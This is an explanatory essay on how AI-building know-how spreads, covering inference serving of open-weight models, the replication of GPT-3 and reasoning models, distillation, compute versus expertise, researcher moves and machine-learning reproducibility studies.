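Several features of gpt-oss were new to the companies hosting it. Kundel (2025), writing for OpenAI in *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*, explains that the company trained the models on its own conversation format, called harmony. The models can also call a tool in the middle of their reasoning, so a host has to send that reasoning back to the model along with the tool's result. OpenAI also stored most of the weights in a relatively new 4-bit format that existing software had to be updated to read.

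To help with this, OpenAI published reference code, tests and a small library that automatically puts messages into the harmony format. But in *Errors in chat template compared to spec* on Hugging Face, a user reported that the chat template released with the weights differed from OpenAI's written specification. A host could therefore have followed the template exactly and still sent the model the wrong text.

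In 2026 Moonshot released a broader set of six tests with Kimi K2.6 and promised a public leaderboard of hosts' results. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of the low scores users reported came from wrong settings, such as temperature, so Moonshot's own service now enforces the right ones. Moonshot also found widespread differences between hosts that were harder to explain. One test has the model write very long answers to maths problems, which exposes cache bugs and rounding errors that don't show up in short answers. Running the tests takes about 15 hours on two eight-chip servers.

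Moonshot sells access to its own copy of Kimi, so it gains when customers distrust other hosts. But it also helps these competitors by giving them early access to new models and by working with the developers of vLLM and SGLang to fix faults at the source. Moonshot ends its announcement by saying that the knowledge to run open weights correctly must be open too.

### Matching DeepSeek's serving speed

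A host also needs to answer quickly and cheaply. In the last week of February 2025, DeepSeek published much of the code it used to serve its V3 and R1 models to many users. DeepSeek's *Open Infra Index* (2025) lists these releases and gives an overview of the whole design. Each of DeepSeek's eight-chip machines processed 73,700 input tokens and produced 14,800 output tokens per second.

DeepSeek did not release the complete serving program. In April, it explained that it had started the program from a copy of vLLM more than a year earlier and customised it heavily. The program also depended on the company's internal cluster tools, and the team was too small to maintain it for outsiders. DeepSeek decided instead to share separate components and design improvements with existing open-source projects.

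SGLang's developers used these to rebuild the system on 96 H100 chips, as they reported in *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (LMSYS, 5 May 2025). DeepSeek's models have 671 billion parameters but use only 37 billion for any one token, because most of the parameters are in blocks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of the 256 experts in a layer. The developers spread the experts over many chips, which left more memory for caches, as in the two-server example above.

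Spreading the experts across chips creates a new problem, because some experts are used far more often than others and every chip has to wait for the busiest chip. DeepSeek's load balancer duplicates the heavily used experts and places the copies on different chips. SGLang's developers also ran prefill and decode on separate machines, so that a long new prompt would not interrupt replies already in progress. They split each batch of requests in two as well, so that the chips could compute on one half while data for the other half was in transit.

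DeepSeek had published the idea of splitting batches, but the developers had to solve some problems to implement it. One communication step made the main processor wait. If the program started that step before giving the chips their next piece of work, the chips sat idle, so the developers had the program give the chips their work first.

The table gives tokens per second for each eight-chip machine. The benchmark figures come from DeepSeek's published performance data, which the developers tried to match.

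| Phase | DeepSeek in production | DeepSeek's benchmark | SGLang, measured | SGLang, partly simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 32,206 | 62,713 | 50,302 | 59,337 |
| Decode | 14,800 | 18,598 | 22,282 | 17,373 |

The production figure for prefill is lower than the 73,700 above because it leaves out tokens that DeepSeek had already cached. SGLang's measured prefill was 20% slower than DeepSeek's benchmark, or about 6% slower when the developers simulated a perfectly even load on the experts. For decode, SGLang's measured figure is better than DeepSeek's, but it comes from conversations less than half as long. The 17,373 figure is a fairer comparison, though it assumes the benefit of predicting several tokens at once, a technique SGLang had not fully integrated.

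SGLang's developers also had faster connections between chips than DeepSeek, and communication between chips is what makes this design difficult. DeepSeek used H800 chips, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower connections. SGLang's system took 2 to 5 seconds to begin a reply, and its developers tuned the load balancer on data that matched the test. About ten weeks after DeepSeek began publishing, they had nearly matched its speed under laboratory conditions, but they had not run a service for customers whose requests they couldn't predict.

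Before these improvements, the same weights on the same chips produced less than a fifth as many output tokens. A host with only the weights therefore had the capability, but at roughly five times the necessary cost. The specialists who closed the gap thanked engineers at Nvidia, LinkedIn and several other organisations for help, as well as the developers of Mooncake, a serving system that Moonshot had released. Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* credits such releases with making it easier for everyone to run models reliably.

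Once the developers had published their code, other people could use it without repeating the work. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (July 2025) describes the same approach for Kimi K2 on 128 chips. vLLM's developers built their own system for DeepSeek's models and report that it produced 2,200 tokens per second on each H200 chip, or about 17,600 on a machine with eight.

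When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026) announced that SGLang could serve it the same day. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, confirmed that both SGLang and vLLM worked immediately on most Nvidia chips. On AMD's chips, the model at first gave each user only one or two tokens per second, which is slower than most people read. AMD's engineers made it more than 100 times faster within 26 days, mostly by replacing generic code with code written for their chips. Performance on Nvidia's chips improved too. According to PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek-V4 on GB300 with SGLang*, output per chip rose from about 2,200 to 11,200 tokens per second between April and June, while each user still got about 50.

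Nvidia's serving program, TensorRT-LLM, had a worse problem. Part of it worked only for models with an internal width of 4,096, but V4 Pro's was 7,168. A check detected the mismatch and stopped the program with an error message. Nvidia's engineers responded by removing the check. For more than a week, anyone who ran the model with the default settings got corrupted output without warning, until Shan and colleagues traced the fault and wrote a fix.

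### Which serving skills fit in a package

Engineers can package any part of serving that is the same for everyone who runs a given model on a given chip, including the prompt format, the parser, the recommended settings and the fast arithmetic routines. Once someone has worked these out, other operators only have to install an update, as Azure did. Much of what looked like skill in 2025 was knowledge of this kind.

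Tests can also replace some of an expert's suspicion. If a host knows its copy should get 28 of 30 maths questions right, it can tell that 24 is too few without an engineer who has a feel for the model. But the test needs a trustworthy standard. Moonshot compares hosts with its own service, so somebody has to keep a correct copy running or save its answers. Tests also catch only the faults they trigger, and Nvidia missed the corrupted V4 output even though almost any quality test would have revealed it.

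The remaining skill depends on circumstances that the package's makers cannot know. Balancing load requires knowing which experts a host's customers use most, and this changes as the customers do. An operator also has to decide how much accuracy to give up for arithmetic that uses less compute, or how long users will wait for a reply. New chips and model designs need further work from specialists, which took weeks for V4 on AMD's chips.

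Those specialists usually did not train the models they serve. DeepSeek built its own serving program on vLLM, so the team that trained the models depended on outsiders for serving them. According to Shan and colleagues, the teams behind vLLM and SGLang have each founded a company and raised hundreds of millions of dollars.

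## The case that know-how spreads within months

SGLang's developers came close to DeepSeek's serving speed about ten weeks after DeepSeek began publishing its methods. People who hold the third view think the skill of training models spreads nearly as fast. They accept that this skill is real and that released files don't carry it, but they argue that a company can't keep a useful method to itself for long because engineers change jobs, talk to friends and study rivals' products. On this view, computing power is the firmer limit because engineers can't take it with them when they change jobs.

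### How GPT-3 spread

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020 but did not release the weights. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Ben Cottier, Rethink Priorities, 2022) examines how other developers came to have similar models. It covers nine models and draws on public documents and on interviews or emails with about 30 experts.

DeepMind finished a better model, Gopher, in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Several other companies had comparable models from May 2021 onwards. Meta published the first deliberate replication, OPT-175B, in May 2022, about 23 months after GPT-3. The table gives Cottier's estimates, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets.

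| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including trials | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Time from start to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

Better chips account for much of the saving, since Meta's were up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's. The smaller team and shorter schedule fit the idea that a second attempt is easier. Meta could read GPT-3's settings in OpenAI's paper and use free software for splitting a model across many chips.

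But Meta may not have reproduced GPT-3. Cottier counted a model as a replication if it scored within 2% of the original, and OPT-175B barely passed, averaging about 2% worse over 14 benchmarks. In January 2023 Cottier added a note accepting that OPT-175B was very likely much less capable than GPT-3 overall. Without OPT-175B, the study contains no successful deliberate replication, and Gopher becomes the best evidence that the skill spread quickly.

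DeepMind was an unusually strong follower, however. One of its researchers told Cottier that the company had started scaling up language models before the GPT-3 paper appeared, and that GPT-3 gave the work an extra push. According to Cottier, DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power they needed. The paper's results could show them how useful such models were and how predictably they improved with size, which they had not yet realised.

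Other groups faced more obstacles, and Cottier concludes that the main one was computing, followed by expertise. EleutherAI, an independent group that also set out to replicate GPT-3, relied on donated computing and produced a 20-billion-parameter model that performed significantly worse.

Cottier also estimated how far money could replace experience. With about $2 million of computing, only the top three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 by May 2022, because a team on that budget would have had to get nearly everything right the first time. With about $10 million, four people with two years' combined experience of training models with at least a billion parameters could have done it, because they could have afforded more failures and less efficient training. These figures are rough, and the interval for the larger budget runs from $3 million to $30 million. If they are about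 right, a leading laboratory's experience would have saved roughly $8 million on this task, and a rich company could have succeeded with much less experience.

Published details also saved time, according to Cottier's estimates. EleutherAI saved about a month by copying its settings from the GPT-3 paper instead of searching for its own. The lack of published training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months but Meta by only two weeks, because Meta had more skilled people to write the code. A team with less experience therefore gains more from a full release.

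In all nine cases, the developers had published their settings, the model's architecture and an account of the training. The study is therefore mostly about how fast written knowledge spreads among people able to use it. Cottier expected the leading developers to publish less in future. A harder test would be whether rivals could follow a method whose inventor had published almost nothing.

### Catching up from hints

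*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, describes two attempts of this kind. One began when DeepMind showed at a competition in late 2020 that its AlphaFold 2 system could predict the shapes of proteins far better than earlier methods. Outsiders knew the outline of the design, but not the detailed architecture, how DeepMind had trained it or what measure of error it had used in training.

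Working from an outline of AlphaFold 2, a small academic team built its own system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months and published it on the same day that DeepMind published its paper. On a measure of how closely a predicted shape matches the real one, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on the competition's proteins and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%. Epoch AI calls this "pretty close".

Missing know-how may not explain the whole ten-point gap. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much computing as AlphaFold 2. Nobody knows how well RoseTTAFold would have done with the same amount, though Epoch AI guesses that AlphaFold 2 was the more efficient design.

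The other case is the spread of reasoning models. OpenAI released the first, o1, in 2024, and several laboratories, including DeepSeek, followed within months. DeepSeek's R1 may have needed only a tenth of the computing that o1 did, although the figure for o1 is a guess. The essay also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the technique within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

Rivals learned from o1 that the approach worked, so they could commit people and chips to it with more confidence. Later nuclear programmes had the same advantage after the Americans used the bomb. But the interval between two releases is a poor measure of how long the copying took. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. A rival may also have been working on the same idea already, in which case the know-how did not spread from OpenAI.

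### Training on a rival's answers

A developer can also catch up through distillation. The table shows how well this worked when DeepSeek trained several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on R1's outputs.

| Model | Competition maths (AIME) | Maths problems (MATH) | Graduate science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
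| Distilled, 7 billion parameters | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest model did well on the easier maths problems, but its scores on the other two tests were less than half of R1's. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or some 4 billion tokens. That is less than a thousandth of the text used to pretrain Olmo 3, but the Qwen models had already been pretrained.

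Companies seem to do this to their competitors on a large scale. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads a policy research centre at Georgetown University, summarised the evidence in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). She said Anthropic had reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. Epoch AI calculated that MiniMax alone may have collected around 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used in the experiment above.

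Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute. For a single skill, such as solving maths problems, the reduction can be far larger. But a distilled model may do well on the tests its makers had in mind and worse elsewhere. The leading companies can also withhold their best models. A developer that wants strong reasoning across many tasks probably still has to run its own large-scale reinforcement learning and do the engineering it requires.

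Toner is more cautious. A company can use distillation to speed up or skip some stages of training, mostly by generating data, but can't use it to copy a whole model. Toner thinks distillation is probably not the main reason Chinese developers follow American ones so closely.

Distillation also complicates the case for the third view, because it passes on behaviour without the method. If a developer trains its next model on Claude's answers and that model scores nearly as well as Claude, we can't conclude that the know-how has spread. A gap of only months between a leading model and its imitators may therefore make know-how seem to spread more easily than it does.

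### A tenfold gap in computing

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI doubts that copying and distillation together can make up for a difference this large.

The companies with the most computing power can copy too. They read DeepSeek's papers and can use any method they find there on a larger scale. Researchers also move in both directions, but the leading companies pay more. A junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic earns about twice as much as one at DeepSeek, after adjusting for price differences.

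Copying also takes time. Even if a company understood a rival's method on the day of release, it might need three months to train a new model, and the rival would keep improving its own in the meantime. In practice, the company would first have to find out which details mattered. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs. Some of those experiments must test their own ideas, but they could presumably skip many of the others if they could learn all they needed from rivals.

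Epoch AI admits that its evidence is limited and does not rule out a breakthrough that would let a poorer laboratory catch up. A statistical study by researchers at MIT gives more direct support for the importance of computing. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted this equation, where p is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning:

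ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period + developer + remainder

The left-hand side converts a percentage to a scale with no upper limit. Ten times as much computing adds 0.79 on that scale, which would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. The period term captures progress that all developers share. The developer term captures what one company does better than others with the same computing, and the remainder captures what is specific to a single model.

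For the best models, computing explained 80% to 90% of performance. The amount used for the top model grew about 5,000-fold over the period, while shared progress in methods was equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase. Some developers, however, used their computing up to 61 times as efficiently as small developers did. Mertens and colleagues conclude that companies' private methods matter less for reaching the frontier than for making small models that perform well.

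This last finding counts against the view that know-how doesn't matter much. Private methods make the most difference below the frontier, which is where a group trying to rebuild last year's model cheaply is working. The developer term also includes the benefits of good data and of distillation from a stronger model, so a company could score well on it without being better at training.

The result for the frontier has a different problem, which is that every model in the data came from a team that managed to train it. A company that bought 5,000 times as much computing and failed to keep the run stable would not appear. Large amounts of computing and the skill to use them therefore occur together in the sample, so the equation's estimate of the effect of computing includes the effect of skill. xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 partly separate the two, because Epoch AI thinks they probably got less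 out of their computing than other leading models did. This suggests that a company can get close to the frontier with less efficient methods by buying more computing, though xAI still needed people who could complete such runs.

### How methods leave a company

According to the RAND study of stolen weights and methods, companies find it hard to keep know-how to themselves because some of the most valuable methods are very short. Participants in its workshop thought even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, on which nearly all current language models depend, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Other methods are harder to pass on because they consist of tens of thousands of lines of code.

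Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe several properties that affect how a method spreads or how much it is worth to a rival. One is observability, or whether outsiders can detect the method from the product. Anyone who used o1 could see that it reasoned before answering, so competitors knew what to aim for without hiring anybody from OpenAI. But a small change to the training procedure may leave no visible trace, so rivals will probably learn of it only from someone who has worked with it.

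Another property is transferability, or how well the method works on other models and chips. Marin's formula for the learning rate is useful to many teams, but a fix for one cluster's storage system may be useless elsewhere. Much of the experience in Hugging Face's playbook is closer to the storage fix, and it might stay with the original team simply because nobody else has much use for it.

The third is shelf life, or how long a method remains an advantage before others discover it or find something better. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a secret method that cut the computing threefold would be worth about a year of the field's ordinary progress, and one that cut it tenfold would be worth about 27 months. Rivals would eventually reach the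 same efficiency without a leak, although by then the method's owner would probably have moved on to a better one.

The workshop's participants worried more about people than about hacking. Employees may give something away at a conference without realising it is sensitive. Former employees take their knowledge with them and may not recognise which parts are proprietary. Toner adds that a valuable secret may be a single sentence, and that such secrets often travel between companies and countries "inside the heads of researchers".

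These are expert opinions about what could leak, and nobody has measured how much actually does. They also concern ideas more than judgement. Someone who hears at a party that a rival has changed its optimiser still has to make the change work, as Marin did when it tried to stabilise its 32-billion-parameter training run.

Strong protection would make research harder. At the highest of RAND's five security levels, researchers could not work on sensitive methods from home, would face travel restrictions and might live on site. Different people would know different parts of the work, and nobody could belong to more than one of the most sensitive groups. This would slow the spread of know-how, but it would also keep a company's own researchers from learning from one another. As long as companies find these restrictions too burdensome, their methods will probably continue to leak.

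### Meta's new laboratory

In 2025 Meta hired researchers from rival companies for a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, led by Alexandr Wang. The hiring is a rough test of whether skill moves with people. If it does, Meta's models should have improved sharply after the recruits had time to work.

In April 2026 the group released its first model, Muse Spark. The Decoder reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis judged it to have closed Meta's gap to the frontier in a single release. *Life After Llama* reports that it came fourth on Artificial Analysis's overall index. It did less well on a test of office tasks that requires a model to work as an agent, scoring 1,427 points against 1,676 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

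Meta's most relevant claim is about efficiency, because buying more chips does not explain an efficiency gain. *Introducing Muse Spark* followed nine months in which the team rebuilt its pretraining methods. According to Fortune (2026), Meta said it could now match Llama 4 Maverick, which it had released a year before, with less than a tenth of the computing. At the rate RAND cites, a tenfold gain would take the field over two years.

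Better methods therefore probably contributed, but it is hard to tell how many arrived with the new staff. Meta could also have learned from papers, from rivals' products or from its own mistakes with Llama 4. A tenfold difference between two models from one company is not unusual. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold difference in efficiency between the 10th and 90th percentiles of a single developer's models. Meta has not disclosed Muse Spark's architecture, training data or methods, so outsiders can't check where the ideas came from.

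In October 2026 Meta released two stronger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. On the company's own benchmarks they matched or beat the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Fried (2026), in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, calls them an important test of Meta's spending on researchers and computing.

Meta spent on both computing and know-how, so the result can't separate their effects. It trained the models at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power. *Muse Wonder* (2026) reports that Muse Wonder Full does better than Muse Spark 1.3 on tasks that neither model was post-trained on, even after allowing for its higher scores on the tasks it was post-trained on. Meta attributes this to larger and stronger base models. Training a larger base model takes more computing, but it also takes know-how.

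Meta's case shows that a company can get from a disappointing model to the frontier in about 14 months if it hires experienced people and gives them enormous resources. But Meta had been training large models for years, so its recruits joined an organisation that already had engineers, data and software. A newcomer with the same recruits might have needed longer.

### Departures and lawsuits

Many people who move to a new laboratory soon move again. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that several of Meta's prized recruits left quickly, some for OpenAI. In the summer of 2026, Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who won a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left Google for Anthropic. Four co-founders of the start-up Thinking Machines left within a year.

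On this evidence, the leading AI companies are better connected than Collins's laser laboratories were. Axios describes them as a single, tightly connected ecosystem. If one company uses a method, someone at another is likely to be familiar with it before long.

But the same evidence partly supports the view that skill stays with experienced people. Companies would not compete so hard for a small circle of researchers if anyone could learn what they know from papers. Some of those researchers expect their bargaining power to fall as AI systems take over more of the work, which implies that their skill is still scarce. That skill can spread quickly among a few rich companies and hardly reach anyone else.

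A researcher who leaves also takes only part of what the team knows. Research programmes depend on trust and long collaboration, and according to Axios, frequent departures interrupt projects and unsettle those who stay. Some of a laboratory's ability may therefore belong to the group, like Collins's collective tacit knowledge. If so, hiring one famous researcher will transfer less than hiring several colleagues who work well together.

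Lawsuits have so far revealed little about the skills departing employees take with them. Apple has sued OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees work. It alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to draw confidential information out of job applicants. The case had no reported outcome when Axios described it in August 2026.

In January 2026 Linwei Ding became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the American Economic Espionage Act. As Toner recounts, Ding had taken large amounts of confidential information while working at Google, much of it about the company's AI chips. This was a theft of documents, and Toner's account does not show whether anyone could have used them to build a comparable chip. Courts can examine copied files much more easily than an engineer's memory, so such cases will tend to reveal the spread of explicit knowledge and miss that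 of tacit knowledge.

### DeepSeek's home-trained staff

DeepSeek is evidence against the idea that know-how has to arrive with experienced recruits. According to a 2025 Hoover Institution study, DeepSeek's researchers had largely trained in China, yet the company released R1 within months of o1. If anything, the movement of researchers seems to have favoured the United States, since Epoch AI reports that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

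Researchers educated in China can learn American methods without anyone leaving an American laboratory. DeepSeek's staff could read the same papers and use the same free software as everyone else, and could learn from o1 that reasoning models were worth building. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also attribute some of the company's success to distillation from reasoning models.

Epoch AI also credits DeepSeek's researchers with two ideas of their own, a way to shrink the memory a model needs while answering and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. Other developers could then copy both. Toner warned the senators against assuming that Chinese progress depends only on theft. Some of what looks like know-how spreading from OpenAI to DeepSeek was capable researchers at DeepSeek solving similar problems independently.

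They could afford to do so. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware. That is modest beside the largest American budgets, but it would pay for a great many experiments. The $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model made the achievement look very cheap, but it covered only the computing for the final training run and left out all the earlier research and trial runs.

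DeepSeek also doesn't seem to have had an extraordinary secret. Mertens and colleagues estimate that it used its computing power only 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, far below the best in their sample. The company probably didn't need many people from the leading American laboratories, but it needed capable engineers, several years of practice and enough chips to learn from its own failures, none of which a group gets by just downloading R1.

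## What reproduction studies show about papers and code

The three views differ on whether documents are enough to rebuild a result, whether machines can supply what the documents leave out, and what holders of released weights can still do once the makers stop helping. The best evidence on the first question comes from reproductions, in which other people try to obtain a published result using what its authors published. Researchers have tried this with thousands of machine learning papers. Unlike Collins's laser builders, they have often succeeded from a paper alone, but many papers leave out something that matters.

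### One programmer and 255 papers

Edward Raff, a researcher at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, spent years implementing algorithms from papers, mostly for his own software library, and kept notes on each attempt. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), he used those notes to study what makes a paper reproducible without its authors' code. The sample contained 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017. He excluded any paper if he had seen its code before succeeding or knew its authors well.

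Raff wrote the code himself, using standard libraries, and generally counted a paper as reproduced if he could confirm at least 75% of its claims. He allowed some leeway on speed, so a claim that a method was 700 times faster would pass if his version was 300 times faster. By this standard he reproduced 162 papers, or 63.5%.

He then recorded 26 features of each paper and tested which of them went with success. The table shows some of the results.

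| Feature of the paper | Attempted | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Raff needed one reading to implement it | 45 | 45 (100%) |
| Two or three readings | 78 | 70 (90%) |
| Four or five readings | 57 | 33 (58%) |
| Six or more readings | 75 | 14 (19%) |
| Authors gave the settings, or how they chose them | 192 | 138 (72%) |
| Authors did not | 55 | 21 (38%) |
| Authors had released code | 136 | 92 (68%) |
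| Authors had not | 119 | 70 (59%) |

The number of readings was the strongest predictor, but it partly measures the difficulty it is supposed to explain. The settings are better evidence that written detail helps, though partial detail may not. Raff reproduced 14 of the 17 papers with pseudocode (an outline of a program) that was nearly as detailed as real code, but only 23 of the 57 that gave a terse list of steps. He reproduced 58 of the 79 papers with no pseudocode, perhaps because their authors had explained the method properly in some other way.

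The small difference between papers with and without released code was not statistically significant. Since Raff never looked at the code, this result shows only that authors who share code don't necessarily write more complete papers. The year of publication made no difference either.

Raff also emailed authors about 50 papers. He received replies about 26 and reproduced 22 of those. He reproduced only one of the 24 papers whose authors did not reply. This looks much like Collins's finding that laser builders needed to talk to someone who had already succeeded.

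The parallel is weaker than it looks from the numbers. Authors who answer questions may also have kept better records or had more confidence in their results, and Raff points out that a reply may have made him try harder. He often wrote to ask about unclear notation or missing details, so the papers he asked about were probably more difficult. He reproduced 139 (68%) of the 205 papers whose authors he did not contact. In all, he reproduced 140 papers without hearing from their authors, whereas Collins found nobody who had built the laser from written sources alone.

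The kind of contact also differed. The Glasgow physicists spent weeks beside a Russian colleague who could show them how much grease to put on a thread, while Raff's correspondents sent him text. If their replies made the difference, he mostly lacked what Collins would call relational tacit knowledge, which they could have put in their papers.

These figures don't account for the help Raff had. Other people had already reproduced many of the better-known algorithms, and he could learn from lecture notes and similar material. His longest successful attempt took four and a half years of intermittent work, and a study that ended sooner would have recorded it as a failure. Raff therefore suggests measuring how long a reproduction takes instead of classing papers as reproducible or not. He made all 255 attempts himself, and someone with different training might have struggled with different papers.

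### What made PPO work

A paper can also attribute a method's success to the wrong part of it. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that this had probably happened with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular reinforcement learning method from 2017.

In this kind of reinforcement learning, a program called a policy assigns a probability to each action it could take. It tries some actions, and training then raises the probability of those that turned out well. The results of those actions come from the old policy and are a poor guide to a new policy that behaves very differently, so each update has to be fairly small.

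An earlier method, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones and keeps the average change below a limit. This takes a lot of computing. PPO uses a cheaper rule. Let ρ be an action's new probability divided by its old one, and let A be its advantage, or how much better it turned out than expected. PPO adjusts the policy to maximise the average of

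min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest value inside it. Suppose that ε is 0.2 and an action turned out well. Raising its probability by 20% increases the total, but raising it further adds nothing.

Engstrom and colleagues read the standard PPO code, which OpenAI had published, and found that besides this clipping rule it contained nine changes that the PPO paper barely described or left out. For example, the code divided rewards by a running measure of their spread and set the network's starting weights in an unusual way. Researchers had widely credited the clipping rule for PPO's advantage over TRPO, but the TRPO programs they used for comparison did not have these other changes.

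Engstrom and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of four of the changes to find out which ones mattered. They trained two simulated walking robots with each combination, using five random seeds and a range of learning rates. Three of the changes were necessary for the highest rewards: scaling the rewards, setting the starting weights and gradually lowering the learning rate.

They then trained PPO without the extra changes and TRPO with versions of them, using at least 80 trained agents for each estimate. The extra changes affected the reward much more than the choice between PPO and TRPO did. According to the summary in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), PPO did about as well without clipping, and TRPO matched PPO once it had the same additions.

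The mathematics helps explain why clipping did so little. At the start of each round, the new policy matches the old one, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect on the first update. That update can push a ratio well outside the permitted range. Clipping then removes the incentive to push it further but does not bring it back. In the experiments, ratios regularly went outside the range.

Faithfully implementing the main idea of the PPO paper would therefore have given disappointing results. Anyone who ran OpenAI's code would have got good results without knowing why, like the laser builders who copied a short lead because they had seen one. The published code let people reproduce performance they could not get from the paper, but it did not explain why it worked, and the inventors may not have known either.

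The code did let outsiders look for one. Later researchers listed 37 details that a programmer needs to reproduce PPO on Atari games, according to the same survey. Others studied how reinforcement learning programs handle the end of a trial, which the survey ranks as the most consequential detail. If a simulated robot falls over, it can earn no more reward, so the program should value its next state at zero. If the robot is still walking when a time limit stops the trial, its next state still has value. A program that uses zero in both cases teaches the robot that no more reward follows when it walks well until the time limit.

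The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) now includes a table of such details and treats the implementation as part of the algorithm. Within a few years, students could read what had previously existed only in a program. This took many experiments, and one of the studies in the survey trained 250,000 agents.

### What authors publish as code

OpenAI's PPO code worked, but a lot of research code is hard to run. Wolter and Veeramacheneni (2025), in *Position*, checked the code repositories linked from papers at three leading conferences. Of the 1,008 they found for the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), 95% had a readme file, which normally introduces the project. About half had a licence. Without one, other people can look at the code but have little right to use it. Although 90% of the repositories used Python, only 39% had either of the two files that usually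 list the other software a program needs.

Without such a list, a later user may have to guess which version of each library the authors used. Authors can create either file with one command, so lack of skill doesn't explain the omission. The figure somewhat overstates the problem because some authors put the list in a different file, but having a file doesn't guarantee that its contents are correct. Only about a quarter of the ICML repositories were packaged for easy installation, and automated tests were rare.

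Wolter and Veeramacheneni accept that such tests are expensive for programs that train neural networks, and that strict rules might lead authors to withhold their code. Authors may already be doing so, since *Position* (2026), a paper on verifiability, reports that the share of accepted papers with accessible code has recently fallen at leading conferences.

Code that runs may still not produce the results in the paper. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an AI system to check 100 randomly chosen papers from the conference against their code, which had been released for 87 of them. Only 8 papers had code that the system could find for every result it traced. The system reported 609 discrepancies, mostly missing code or differences between what a paper described and what its code did. Eleven researchers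 checked 120 of these findings and judged 1.7% of them incorrect, so the system seems to have reported few false discrepancies.

These gaps limit what a reader can learn even from a long release. Raff and Farris (2022) also argue, in *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility*, that published code can help people repeat a result while delaying their understanding of it, and give two widely used methods, word2vec and Adam, as examples. People who can run a program have less reason to check whether the paper describes it correctly.

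### Two thousand papers in nineteen days

From 15 July to 2 August 2026, Hugging Face and the research site AlphaXiv ran a challenge inviting people to reproduce papers from that year's ICML with coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants published 6,816 logbooks of their attempts, covering 2,226 papers.

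Hugging Face's instructions, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, told the agents to divide a paper into its main claims and test each one. If the authors had published no code or data, the agent still had to attempt the work from the paper. It could run a small "toy" version only if the real experiment was unavailable or infeasible, and had to label that version as a toy. An automated judge then gave a verdict on each claim.

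At least one claim held up in 51% of the papers, and 12% (266 papers) held up in full. Participants disproved or contested at least one claim in 23% of the papers. So at least a quarter of the papers had neither a verified nor a contested claim. Many cases were inconclusive because materials were missing or tests were run at reduced scale.

The verdicts need some caution because Hugging Face awarded points for each claim, which rewarded speed. A participant got two points for fully confirming or refuting a claim and one for a toy version. The two leading contestants each had more than 350 logbooks. JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, tested a paper about processing long texts by giving a commercial model ten maths problems, which provides almost no evidence about the paper's method. JIghomena expected only toy-scale points for the entry.

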